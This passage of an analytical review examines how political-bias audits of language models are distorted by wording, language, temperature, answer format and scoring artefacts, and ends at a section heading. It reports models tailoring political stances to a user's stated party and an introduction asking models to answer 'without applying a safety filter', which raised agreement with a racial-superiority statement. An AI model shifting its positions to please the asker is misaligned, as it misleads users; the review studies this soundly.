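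Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instruction phrasing, option labels and option order mattered too, while numerical precision mattered least. Shifts of 0.5 to 0.8 points could easily reorder two models half a point apart, but they do not usually make a clearly left-leaning model score as right-leaning. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had an average economic score of −2.73, more than three times the size of a 0.8-point shift.

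Option order can have a larger effect on scores if researchers don't control for it. A model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis, and so look quite authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues controlled for this by averaging over four arrangements, in which they reversed the labels, the options, both or neither.

One of their introductions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a separate experiment with written answers, this introduction made the social score more authoritarian for all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. It also raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. These shifts are mostly larger than the language effect, but I would not count them as wording instability, because the introduction asks for a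 different kind of answer.

The 300 combinations don't include paraphrases of a statement within a language, so they miss the kind of change in answers that Haller and colleagues studied. The total instability of these models is therefore probably higher than the published figures.

### Why a temperature of zero does not remove the noise

Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature did not remove the uncertainty. To see why, suppose "agree" counts as +1 and "disagree" as −1, and the model gives "agree" a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another. At temperature 1, it answers in proportion to those probabilities, so its average score changes from +0.1 to −0.1 between wordings. At temperature 0, it always gives the likelier answer, so its score changes from +1 to −1.

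| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, first wording | +0.1 | +1 |
| Average answer, second wording | −0.1 | −1 |
| Run-to-run variance | 0.99 | 0 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total variance | 1 | 1 |

The model is just as undecided in both columns. At temperature 0 a ten-point change in probability becomes a complete reversal.

Debevc and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for their four largest models, and total volatility stayed roughly flat. At high temperatures, most of it came from the spread of probability over the answers, while small changes to the prompt accounted for more of it at low temperatures. This shift was large in the Qwen models and small in the Gemma models, possibly because Gemma's probabilities were already close to 0 or 100%. Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1 for estimating a model's position.

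Temperature can change where the variance appears without changing lean. In the table above, the average over the two wordings is zero at both temperatures. Kamal and colleagues tested whether average Political Compass scores moved in four small open models. They found no significant effect of temperature, whereas the choice among ten prompts strongly affected the economic score. Their temperature result is consistent with the table, because a test of averages would not detect a change in where the variance appears.

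Models also differ widely in how much their scores vary between identical runs. Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models the Political Compass test ten times each, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, got the same economic score every time. MiniMax-01's economic scores had a standard deviation of 0.89, so one run could easily differ from the next by a point. A single error bar for all models would be too wide for GPT-4.1 and too narrow for MiniMax-01.

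### Does the language of the question matter?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked whether language changes how models compare with each other, which matters more to a buyer or regulator than each model's exact coordinates. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, four times each. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis.

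Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs out of ten on average, so for these models the English ranking barely predicted the others. Part of the disagreement is sampling error, because some of the reversed pairs had nearly equal scores. Five models is also a small group.

Translation could explain some of the differences between languages, because a translated statement may be milder or harsher than the original. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore repeated the test with independent Spanish and French translations. The broad pattern held, but the size of particular shifts changed, and the direction of some depended on the wording or the questionnaire. That makes it hard to say that a given model is, for instance, further left in French.

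Findings on the effect of language differ. Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages and found that changing the language spread the scores about two and a half times as widely as assigning the model a nationality did. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found negligible overall differences between five Western European languages on 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires.

The choice of models may explain much of that gap. Weeber and colleagues started with 15 models and kept the six that passed their robustness criteria, which probably removed many of the models whose answers would have changed most. The languages they tested were also closely related. The result is encouraging for a robust model in German or Spanish, but it is weak evidence about a typical model in Northern Sotho, where *Bias Beyond Borders* found the average stance on the opposite side from English.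 Languages with more training data are affected too. Debevc and colleagues saw shifts in French and German comparable to those in Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian.

The language of a prompt may sometimes push answers toward one side, beyond adding noise. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 disputed issues and found that changing the prompt's language was the most effective of its methods for changing a stance. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. This could come from the training text, or from treating the language as a clue to who is asking, in which case it would be user accommodation.

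### Choosing an option and writing an answer

Chatbot users rarely give the model four labelled options, so it matters whether multiple-choice results carry over to written replies. Debevc and colleagues had the models write an answer in English first and then choose the option that matched it. In ordinary chat, the economic score was 0.65 lower and the social score 0.72 lower than in direct multiple choice. With only 12 exactly matching prompts per model, the uncertainty intervals for both differences included zero. When the model reasoned at length before answering, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54.

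Qwen models' social scores also varied less across prompts with the reasoning mode on, with a standard deviation typically 0.56 times that with the mode off. But their economic scores moved 0.33 points to the left on average. An auditor who looked only at the spread might miss this shift and conclude that the same position had been measured more precisely. The two modes also used different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

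The most realistic test of format so far uses politicians' own posts. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts from about 200 politicians in 23 countries. They measured a model's stance on a post in three ways: five multiple-choice questions, a written reply to the politician, and a comment quoting the post. A second model then labelled each reply and comment as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain.

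The comparison of three methods (multiple choice, a reply and a quoting comment) used 2,000 cases, all from one 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. It excluded 540 cases in which fewer than four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. In the remaining 1,460, all three methods agreed 48.9% of the time. The multiple-choice result matched the reply in 59.8% of cases and the quoting comment in 55.4%. The two written formats matched each other in 75.8% (the source text misnames this pair, but the counts fit no other reading). The cases with full agreement made up only 36% of the original 2,000.

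Many of the mismatches in the other half were between a definite stance and a neutral one, rather than reversals of the model's politics. In a separate comparison of the five multiple-choice prompts, this Gemma model's agreement rose from about 50% to 68% when Osman and colleagues left out neutral and unsure answers. Two people read 30 of the cases where the three methods disagreed and found 22 weak or qualified stances, ten answers that missed the post's main point, nine complaints of missing context and five refusals.

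The labelling model also makes mistakes. A human check found that it labelled 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 quoting comments correctly. If its errors are independent, it would label both texts correctly in only about 71% of cases, even if the author were perfectly consistent. But the readers of the 30 disagreements found only three wrong labels, so labelling errors are unlikely to be the main cause. The 48.9% is best read as the chance that one fairly small model's multiple-choice stance on short, often ambiguous posts stays the same through two changes of format.

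Larger models did not reliably give more consistent answers. Among the Gemma models, agreement between the five multiple-choice prompts was highest at 4 billion parameters (64.2%) and lower at 1 billion and 12 billion. But all the models in that comparison were small by current standards.

### How can the model explain over 90% of the variance?

Sakhawat and colleagues found scores to be much more stable. They gave seven models three political questionnaires with ten different opening lines, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". On the Political Compass economic axis, differences between models accounted for 97% of the variance in scores and the opening line for about 0.5%.

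That is compatible with everything above, because the model's share is a ratio:

model's share = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

It rises when the auditor picks models that differ a lot or prompts that hardly differ. Sakhawat and colleagues did both. Six of their models had average economic scores between −6.3 and −2.5, while Grok 4.1 Fast was at +3.0. The opening lines of their prompts mean nearly the same thing, and they didn't reword the statements because, they argued, a reworded standard questionnaire would have to be validated again.

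The next table shows the share, recalculated from their published averages and standard deviations. The last column shows what the share would be if prompts moved each model's score with a standard deviation of 0.8, the upper end of the language effect in Debevc and colleagues.

| Models | Standard deviation between models | Model's share, ten opening lines | Model's share, stronger prompt changes |
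|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2.89 | 99% | 93% |
| Without Grok | 1.22 | 96% | 70% |
| Only GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen | 0.39 | 86% | 19% |

The stronger changes disturb every model equally in all three rows, but they account for little of the variance when the group includes Grok and most of it when the group is three similar models. When differences between models account for a high share of the variance, the audit can distinguish these particular models under these particular prompts. The standard deviation in compass points is more useful to a user who wants to know how far one model's answer will move, because the share doesn't measure that.

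The opening line's tiny share counts only shifts common to all seven models. If a line moves one model left and another right, that movement goes into a remainder, along with chance variation between runs. On the authority axis of SapplyValues, one of the other questionnaires, the choice of model explains 73% of the variation, the opening line explains 1%, and the remainder is 26%. The headline figure of over 90% does not cover this axis.

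In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash took the Political Compass ten times with no opening line, averaging −5.3 on economics, and once with each of the ten opening lines, averaging −6.3. The scores with the different lines had a standard deviation of only 0.23. Having an opening line may therefore matter much more than which line is used, and comparing only the ten lines with each other cannot detect that. Google could also have changed the model between the two rounds, which might explain the difference.

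### Does instability rule out bias?

If rewording a question changes a model's answer, the model arguably has no political view to measure. According to Alali and colleagues, Lunardi and colleagues make a version of this argument, holding that inconsistent answers may reflect a lack of conceptual understanding rather than a stable political bias. On this view, consistent answers may show a genuine leaning.

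The argument has some force for single issues. If a model supports a higher minimum wage in half the wordings and opposes it in the other half, an auditor cannot say that it favours either side. Alali and colleagues found a stable stance in 118 of 216 model-issue pairs, and for many of the others, a claim about "the model's position" would depend on the prompt. But some of their prompts supplied arguments for one side, so not all of those changes are erratic.

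A model with scattered answers can still have a lean, because the average of those answers can be reliably different from zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's stable position is −0.2 on every item, on the scale from −1 to +1, and that its answers vary around that position with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 0.6. About 37% of its answers then fall on the right, and someone who asked a few questions could fairly call it inconsistent. But over 62 items in ten independent wordings each, the standard error of the average is 0.6/√620 = 0.024, so the lean is more than eight standard errors from zero. Like model E's small push, this lean would add up over many conversations, even though no single answer was predictable.

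Real audits have found both unstable answers and an overall lean. Faulborn and colleagues scored 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of bias were often unstable, but that models trained to follow instructions generally scored further left. In the study by Debevc and colleagues, the larger models leaned left and libertarian on average across the 300 combinations, and so did most of their individual answers. The smallest Gemma model had no detectable lean, and Lunardi and colleagues may well be right about that model.

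As the previous section showed, averaging doesn't remove an effect that all the prompts share, so the wordings have to vary. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses thousands of real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, so no single phrasing has much influence. This should make the estimate of lean more reliable, but the instructions around the motions still need to vary, and without several wordings of the same motion, the benchmark can't measure how unstable each answer is.

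A model's average score can also be reliable without reflecting a political view. The model that always picks the first option gets +4.36 on the social axis every time. In the benchmark by Osman and colleagues, the Israeli model DictaLM never opposed a post from any political group in the five countries they report, and they interpret this as a general habit of agreeing. On a questionnaire where agreement more often counts as left, such a model would get the same left-leaning score every time. Asking about both a statement and its reverse exposes the habit. Alali and colleagues asked whether Russia was justified in starting its military campaign against Ukraine in 2022 and also whether it was unjustified. Answering yes to both would indicate only a tendency to say yes.

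## Does a score near the centre mean moderate answers?

A model that agrees with everything will score close to zero on a questionnaire where agreement counts as left on half the statements and right on the other half. A model that is far left on some issues and far right on others can get the same score, and so can one that always picks the mild options, though only this last model is moderate in the usual sense.

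### The same problem with voters

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in several interviews over four years. Many switched sides between interviews with no clear trend, and he concluded that a large part of the public had no real opinion on some questions and answered almost at random. Random answers average out near the middle, so people without opinions can look like centrists.

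David Broockman raised a different problem in 2016. Researchers usually build a voter's left-right score from yes-or-no answers. Such a score measures how consistently the voter sides with the left or the right, not how extreme each opinion is. Someone who wants to deport every illegal immigrant and have the state take over all healthcare could score as a moderate.

Anthony Fowler and colleagues tried to tell these people apart in *Moderates* (2023). They assumed that respondents belong to several hidden groups and used a mixture model to estimate which group best explains each person's full set of answers. People in the first group answer according to their position on a left-right scale. Those in the second have opinions that don't fit such a scale, and those in the third answer without regard to what the questions are about.

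The sorting relies on the pattern of answers. For example, a questionnaire might contain six left-wing proposals, three mild and three far-reaching. A true centrist has a 90% chance of supporting each mild proposal and a 10% chance of supporting each far-reaching one, while someone whose opinions follow no scale has a 50% chance of supporting each of the six.

Ann supports the three mild proposals and rejects the others. The chance of that pattern is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 for a centrist and 0.5⁶ = 0.016 for someone with no scale, so if the two groups are equally large, there is a 97% probability that she is a centrist. Ben supports the three far-reaching proposals and rejects the mild ones. A centrist would do that about one time in a million, so Ben almost certainly belongs to the other group, even though he and Ann both support three of the six proposals. The real model also has to estimate the probabilities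 and the group sizes from the answers.

Fowler and colleagues concluded that most apparent moderates really hold centrist positions. Aldahoul and colleagues report that Broockman and Benjamin Lauderdale consider this result an artefact of the mixture model, and think most American voters are better described as holding a mix of strong, opposing opinions. The dispute is hard to settle with yes-or-no answers, because researchers must infer the strength of an opinion from which proposals a person accepts, and that inference depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

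### How guessing looks like centrism on the Political Compass

On the Political Compass, two of the four answers to each statement move the score one way and the other two move it the opposite way. Random answers therefore average 0 on both the economic and social scores.

A single random questionnaire can still score far from the centre. Under the scoring rule that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, scores from random answers have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on economics and 1.2 on social questions. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma's economic score of −2.73 is clearly left-wing as an average over 300 prompts, but about one random questionnaire in six would score at least that far from zero in either direction.

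Always picking the first option, "strongly disagree", gives the (0, +4.36) mentioned in the previous section. The economic score is zero because agreement counts as left on nine of the 18 economic statements and right on the other nine. The 43 social statements split 31 to 12, so 19 answers don't cancel out. One extreme answer moves the social score by about 0.235 points on average, half the distance between the two extreme answers, and 19 × 0.235 ≈ 4.5, close to the published 4.36.

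The plus sign, which means authoritarian, is harder to explain. Agreement is the authoritarian answer to most of the test's social statements, such as those in favour of the death penalty or a one-party state, so rejecting them all should give a libertarian score. This is consistent with the previous section, where an introduction telling models to accept each statement's premise raised both agreement and authoritarian scores. The +4.36 is probably the score of a model that always strongly agrees.

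Some models choose answers based on the order of the options. Aldahoul and colleagues tested the base version of Mistral Nemo, which has not been trained as a chatbot. It answered "support" to every survey question when that option came first, and "oppose" to every question when they reversed the order.

Reversing the options in half the runs removes the false social score, because half the answers then become "strongly agree". But it also moves the model's score to (0, 0), which makes the model look like a centrist. Reversal also doesn't correct for a model that picks the word "agree" wherever it appears.

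### Measuring strength and direction

Debevc and colleagues examine how a central score arises by taking the model's most likely answer to each statement and calculating two shares. Extremeness is the share of statements for which that answer is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Directional agreement is the share for which that answer moves the score towards a target. For a model with no assigned political role, they chose an economically left and socially libertarian target in advance, because earlier audits had found that lean.

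Two of the four answers are strong and two point towards the target, so random answers score 0.50 on both measures. The social statements are uneven, so a model that always gave the same answer could score 31/43, or 0.72. To correct for this, Debevc and colleagues calculate the share separately for statements where agreement is libertarian and statements where it is authoritarian, then average the two. A model that always agrees then scores 1 on one set and 0 on the other, which averages 0.50.

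These are the results without a role:

| Model | Extremeness, economic | Direction, economic | Direction, social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

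The smallest Gemma scores near the centre of the compass, and its answers point left exactly as often as expected by chance. In both families, larger models' answers point left more often. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, about 13 of the 18 economic answers point left and five point right, so the lean comes from many statements rather than a few strong answers.

Debevc and colleagues give 0.50 as the chance level of extremeness, both for random guessing and for habits such as always picking the option in the same position. That can't be right for such habits, because a model that always picks the first option gives a strong answer every time, whichever way round the options are, so its extremeness is 1, while always picking the second option gives 0. The smallest Gemma's 0.79 may just reflect a preference for the first or last option, so it is not good evidence of strong opinions.

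The two measures also can't distinguish strong opinions that cancel from answers that ignore the content. Model C from the first section, which is far left on half the items and far right on the other half, would have a direction of 0.50, and so would a model that guesses. Telling them apart requires another measure, which is how often the answer to one statement stays on the same side when the prompt changes:

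| Pattern | Extremeness | Direction | Same side across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild answers | Near 0 | Any value | Usually |
| Strong opinions that cancel | Near 1 | 0.50 | Always |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | Half the time |
| Always the first option, order reversed in half the prompts | 1 | 0.50 | Half the time |

Without that measure, even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's score of 0.71 is ambiguous. The model might always answer 13 statements on the left and five on the right, which would be wide issue spread, or it might answer each statement on the left in 71% of prompts, which would be wording instability.

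Some indirect evidence suggests that the smallest Gemma ignores the content of the statements. Debevc and colleagues also told the models to answer in five political roles. As a left-wing authoritarian, the largest Gemma gave left-wing answers to 89% of the economic statements, while the smallest stayed at 0.50 in every role. A model with firm but mixed opinions would probably have changed at least some of its answers.

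### Positions on separate issues

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether a model's opinions on different issues cancel out by scoring each issue separately. They asked their models 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. On each issue, a score of 0 represents the position of the average strong Democrat and 1 that of the average strong Republican. The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, cover all eight issues, weighted equally.

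| | Healthcare | Guns | Abortion | Climate | Policing | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.52 | −0.22 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.26 | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | −0.21 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | −0.21 | 1.13 | 0.65 | −0.65 | 1.45 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.30 | – |

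The average score of Phi 3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model, is almost the same as the median voter's. But the model is to the right of strong Republicans on guns and policing, and to the left of strong Democrats on climate. GPT-4o, by contrast, has a clear lean and little issue spread.

Phi is unusual, though. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most of these models lean left, and their liberal and conservative positions don't come close to cancelling out.

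A model can also score below 0 without holding extreme views. Each question allows only two answers, and strong Democrats sometimes give the conservative one, so a model that always gives the liberal answer on an issue scores to the left of their average. That is probably why 32 of the 39 models listed have exactly −0.21 on healthcare. Broockman's objection applies here too, because the score measures how consistently a model picks the liberal answer, which is weak evidence of how radical its views are.

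Each issue score also depends on very few questions. Immigration had only four, and 33 of the 39 models scored exactly 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94, so a single answer can apparently move a model by half the distance between the two parties. Scores can change a lot with a new set of questions. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.70 on abortion but −0.21 with the 2024 survey, on the other side of the median voter. Some of the apparent issue spread in the table probably comes from the survey's choice of questions.

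Free-text answers allow a cleaner comparison between models that answer neutrally and models whose liberal and conservative answers cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that real users had asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, put them to five newer models, and had three language models judge all the answers. The share of liberal answers exceeded the share of conservative ones by 6.3 percentage points for the original GPT answers and 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so their leans were almost equal. But Grok took a side in 34% of its answers and GPT in only 19%. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice.

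Roughly a third of Grok's conservative answers were replies to prompts about alternative histories of Nazi Germany, which are a poor guide to its position on policy. The judges also agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between 19% and 34% is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but its exact size is uncertain.

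### What does a variance of 0.60 show?

Aldahoul and colleagues also measure how inconsistent each model is. They code every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, then take the variance of a model's 46 answers. They conclude that the models are about as consistent as strongly partisan voters, because the models' variance averages 0.60, compared with 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter.

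With only two possible codes, this variance equals the 1 − L² of the second section, or 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of conservative answers. It therefore adds no information beyond the lean. The published figures for three models, before and after training as chatbots, can be used to check this. The counts below treat each published percentage as a share of all 46 questions, because that is the reading that fits every variance.

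| Model | Conservative answers | 4p(1 − p) | Published variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3, base | 17 of 41 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Falcon 3, chat | 9 of 42 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 12 of 46 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 8 of 46 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 21 of 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 9 of 46 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

All six match. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that chatbot training moves a model's positions left and also makes them more coherent. The fall in variance can't support the claim about coherence, because it is a second measure of the same leftward move.

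A variance of 0.60 corresponds to a lean of about −0.63, or 18% conservative answers. If opposing answers cancelled out, the variance would be close to 1. The typical model is not near the centre on this survey, so there is no apparent moderation to explain.

Their alternative measure doesn't solve the problem. It estimates each respondent's position on a left-right scale and treats a more precise estimate as a sign of inconsistency. But most of the survey's discriminating questions are near the middle of the scale, so estimates there are more precise regardless of how consistent the respondents are. The standard deviation across issues in the earlier table is a better measure of issue spread, even though each score is based on few questions.

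Models look more centrist when they vote on bills and court cases. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded whether each vote matched the Republican or the Democratic majority. The median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for Supreme Court cases. A variance of 0.99 means the typical model sided with the two groups of justices about equally often. That could come from balanced opinions, but a model that doesn't recognise which side is conservative will also split its votes, and Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a case rarely makes this clear.

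Aldahoul and colleagues place Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal models on congressional votes, but this position reflects very little consistent voting. When they shuffled the order of the options, the model's votes on the same bills agreed slightly less often than chance would produce, with a kappa of −0.10.

### The Dutch voting-advice test

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its test of chatbots' voting advice eight days before the election on 29 October 2025. Older voters had little interest in such advice, but the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for it and another 18.6% said they might.

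The authority compared the four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters to parties by their answers to policy statements. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the test used 1,500 invented voter profiles and that each chatbot had to name the three best-matching parties. Euronews's figure of 200 profiles per party would imply about 3,000 for the 15 parties then in parliament, so the press accounts disagree about the size of the test.

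Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of all cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, a perfect matcher would rank one of those two first in only 13% of cases. The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) quotes the authority as saying that the chatbots often ended up with the same two parties whatever the user asked.

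Chatbots that give very different advice can have the same left-right average. In a simple example, five parties sit at −0.8, −0.4, 0, +0.4 and +0.8, and each has an equal number of voters who match it perfectly. Three chatbots advise these voters. The first always recommends the matching party. The second sends voters to the nearest outer party and splits the centrists evenly between the two. The third recommends the centre party to everyone.

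| Chatbot | Average recommendation | Average distance from the centre | Correct party | Average distance from the voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0.48 | 100% | 0 |
| Outer parties only | 0 | 0.80 | 40% | 0.32 |
| Centre party only | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.48 |

All three chatbots have a lean of zero, so lean doesn't identify the good one. Extremity alone doesn't either, because voters with extreme views should get extreme recommendations. The chatbot that recommends only the centre party looks perfectly moderate but gives the worst advice of the three. The distance between the recommendation and the voter's own views is the score that matters.

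The Dutch result therefore mainly shows that the chatbots were bad at matching profiles to parties, since each profile had a correct answer and they often missed it. The effect on voters who matched the Christian Democratic CDA is still polarising, because the chatbots gave many of them a party much further from the centre than their own views.

It is less clear whether the chatbots favour extreme parties because they are extreme. PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest parties in the outgoing parliament, so they are probably among the parties mentioned most often in the models' training text. A pull towards the extremes would not explain why GroenLinks-PvdA did better than the smaller Socialist Party, which is further left on economics. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt* reports that the authority blames the way chatbots work, and the authority does not suggest that they have a political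 preference.

A repeat of the test could separate these explanations by giving the chatbots each party's programme with the name removed. If the chatbots then recommended the CDA to CDA voters, they had probably been choosing familiar names. If they still recommended the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA to those voters, the problem would lie in how they compare a voter's views with a programme. A table of recommendations for each party's voters would also show whether left-wing voters at least got a left-wing party.

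## When is variation a response to the user and not noise?

A chatbot that gives voting advice ought to give different voters different answers. It is harder to defend one whose position on the minimum wage depends on who is asking. But its answers are not erratic, because anyone who knows the user's politics can predict them. User accommodation therefore needs its own term in the model of an answer from the second section:

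answer = lean + item effect + user effect + wording effect + run effect

Whether an auditor finds the user effect depends on the prompts. Model D from the first section answers −0.8 to left-wing users and +0.8 to right-wing ones. Suppose it also answers −0.8 when the prompt doesn't describe the user.

| Prompts | Lean | Erratic variance | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user described | −0.8 | 0 | Not measured |
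| Users vary, but the auditor doesn't record which is which | 0 | 0.64 | Not measured |
| Users vary and the auditor records them | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The accommodation score is half the difference between the average answers to right-wing and left-wing users, which here is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. Model B's answers vary just as much, but with the wording of the question, so it would score 0 if both groups used the same mix of wordings.

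An auditor can create the case in the second row by accident, because the wording of a question is a clue to who is asking. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models the same questions in the vocabulary of opposing camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for downloadable models and 4.2% for three closed models. The terms aren't exact synonyms, but an auditor who treated them as paraphrases would record this predictable change as noise.

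### What happens when the asker names a party?

Törnberg and Schimmel tested accommodation directly in April 2026. They put 1,643 questions to six models from five developers, using the Political Compass, a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, and Pew's surveys of Americans. They then repeated 587 of the questions in six versions, one with no introduction and five with introductions that each described a different asker. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses. One introduction read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced the conservative Republican with a progressive Democrat.

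As described in the first section, the conservative introduction cut the share of answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive introduction raised it by only 10 to 17 points. Chance can't explain these shifts. When Törnberg and Schimmel ran the prompts four times, most answers didn't change, and even in the noisiest condition the standard deviation between runs was only about a fifth of the average shift.

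The wording of the introduction may exaggerate the effect, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. They still found a similar, though weaker, pattern when the asker was a researcher at a conservative or a progressive think tank, which is harder to mistake for a request to role-play. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues instead put the user's politics in a short biography. The answers of every model with enough usable data shifted left for liberal users and right for conservative ones, and stated ideology mattered much more than race, gender, age or education.

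Törnberg and Schimmel's headline finding is that models moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. That ratio is less certain than the accommodation itself. It compares average shifts of 0.081 and 0.010 in the distance between a model's answers and those of each party's supporters. Measured in shares of questions, the conservative shift is only about three times as large.

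The distance measure can miss movement to the left. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from left to right, and Democrats choose them in the proportions 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A model that picks the first option is on average 0.3 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.75 steps from Democrats' choices. A model that picks the second is 0.5 + 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.75 steps away, so switching from the second option to the first would not change the measured distance. The small leftward shift also fell from 0.010 to zero when averaged over four runs instead of one, so no meaningful ratio can be calculated from it.

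### Is the default lean a response to the auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel also infer from the asymmetry that models may already answer political questionnaires as if the person asking were on the left, since a progressive introduction changes little. If so, part of the left lean in published audits comes from models adapting their answers to the auditor.

But a model that really leans left would show the same asymmetry, because it has less room to move left. Suppose its position is −0.6 and it moves 1.0 towards any user who states a side. It would answer a conservative at +0.4 and a progressive at −1, the end of the scale. The shifts are 1.0 and 0.4, even though the model has the same tendency to move towards either side and its default answer doesn't depend on a guess about the user.

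The published shares fit this explanation fairly well. Using the midpoint of each range, the share closer to Democrats started at about 73.5%, rose to 89% when users introduced themselves as progressive, and fell to 28.5% when they introduced themselves as conservative. The rise covered 58% of the distance to 100% and the fall covered 61% of the distance to zero, so the two introductions had almost the same effect relative to the room available.

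Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They regard this as a sign of accommodation, but they also say that it is what limited room would produce. There is a statistical problem too. The shift equals the starting position minus the final one, so the starting position is part of both quantities. If the final positions were unrelated to the starting ones, with standard deviations of f and s, the correlation would still be:

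s / √(s² + f²)

With equal standard deviations, the built-in correlation is 0.71. In shares of questions, the final positions were about four times as spread out as the starting ones, which would reduce it to about 0.24, so it probably doesn't explain all of the 0.80. But with only six models, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any explanation. The small number of models also limits the main significance test. Its p-value of 0.031 is the lowest possible with six models, and it means only that all six showed the same asymmetry.

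A separate experiment provides more direct evidence. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models had to name the answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time when the asker was introduced as a progressive, and 19% when introduced as a conservative.

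This suggests that models predict a left-wing answer will be welcome, but the prediction may follow from the answer a model was about to give anyway. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar figure. This person's politics averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint of 4.

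If the default lean were mostly a response to an imagined left-wing researcher, much of it should disappear when the asker is introduced as an ordinary person. On the same 30 questions, introducing the asker as "an ordinary American answering a survey" moved answers 0.035 further from the Democrats on the distance scale than leaving the asker unnamed. Introducing a retiree moved them 0.032 away, and introducing a student doing civics homework moved them 0.008 closer. Introducing the conservative Republican moved them 0.469 away. Models tailoring their answers to the auditor therefore probably explains a small part of the default lean, unless models also treat ordinary Americans as wanting left-wing answers.

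### ChatGPT with memory on and off

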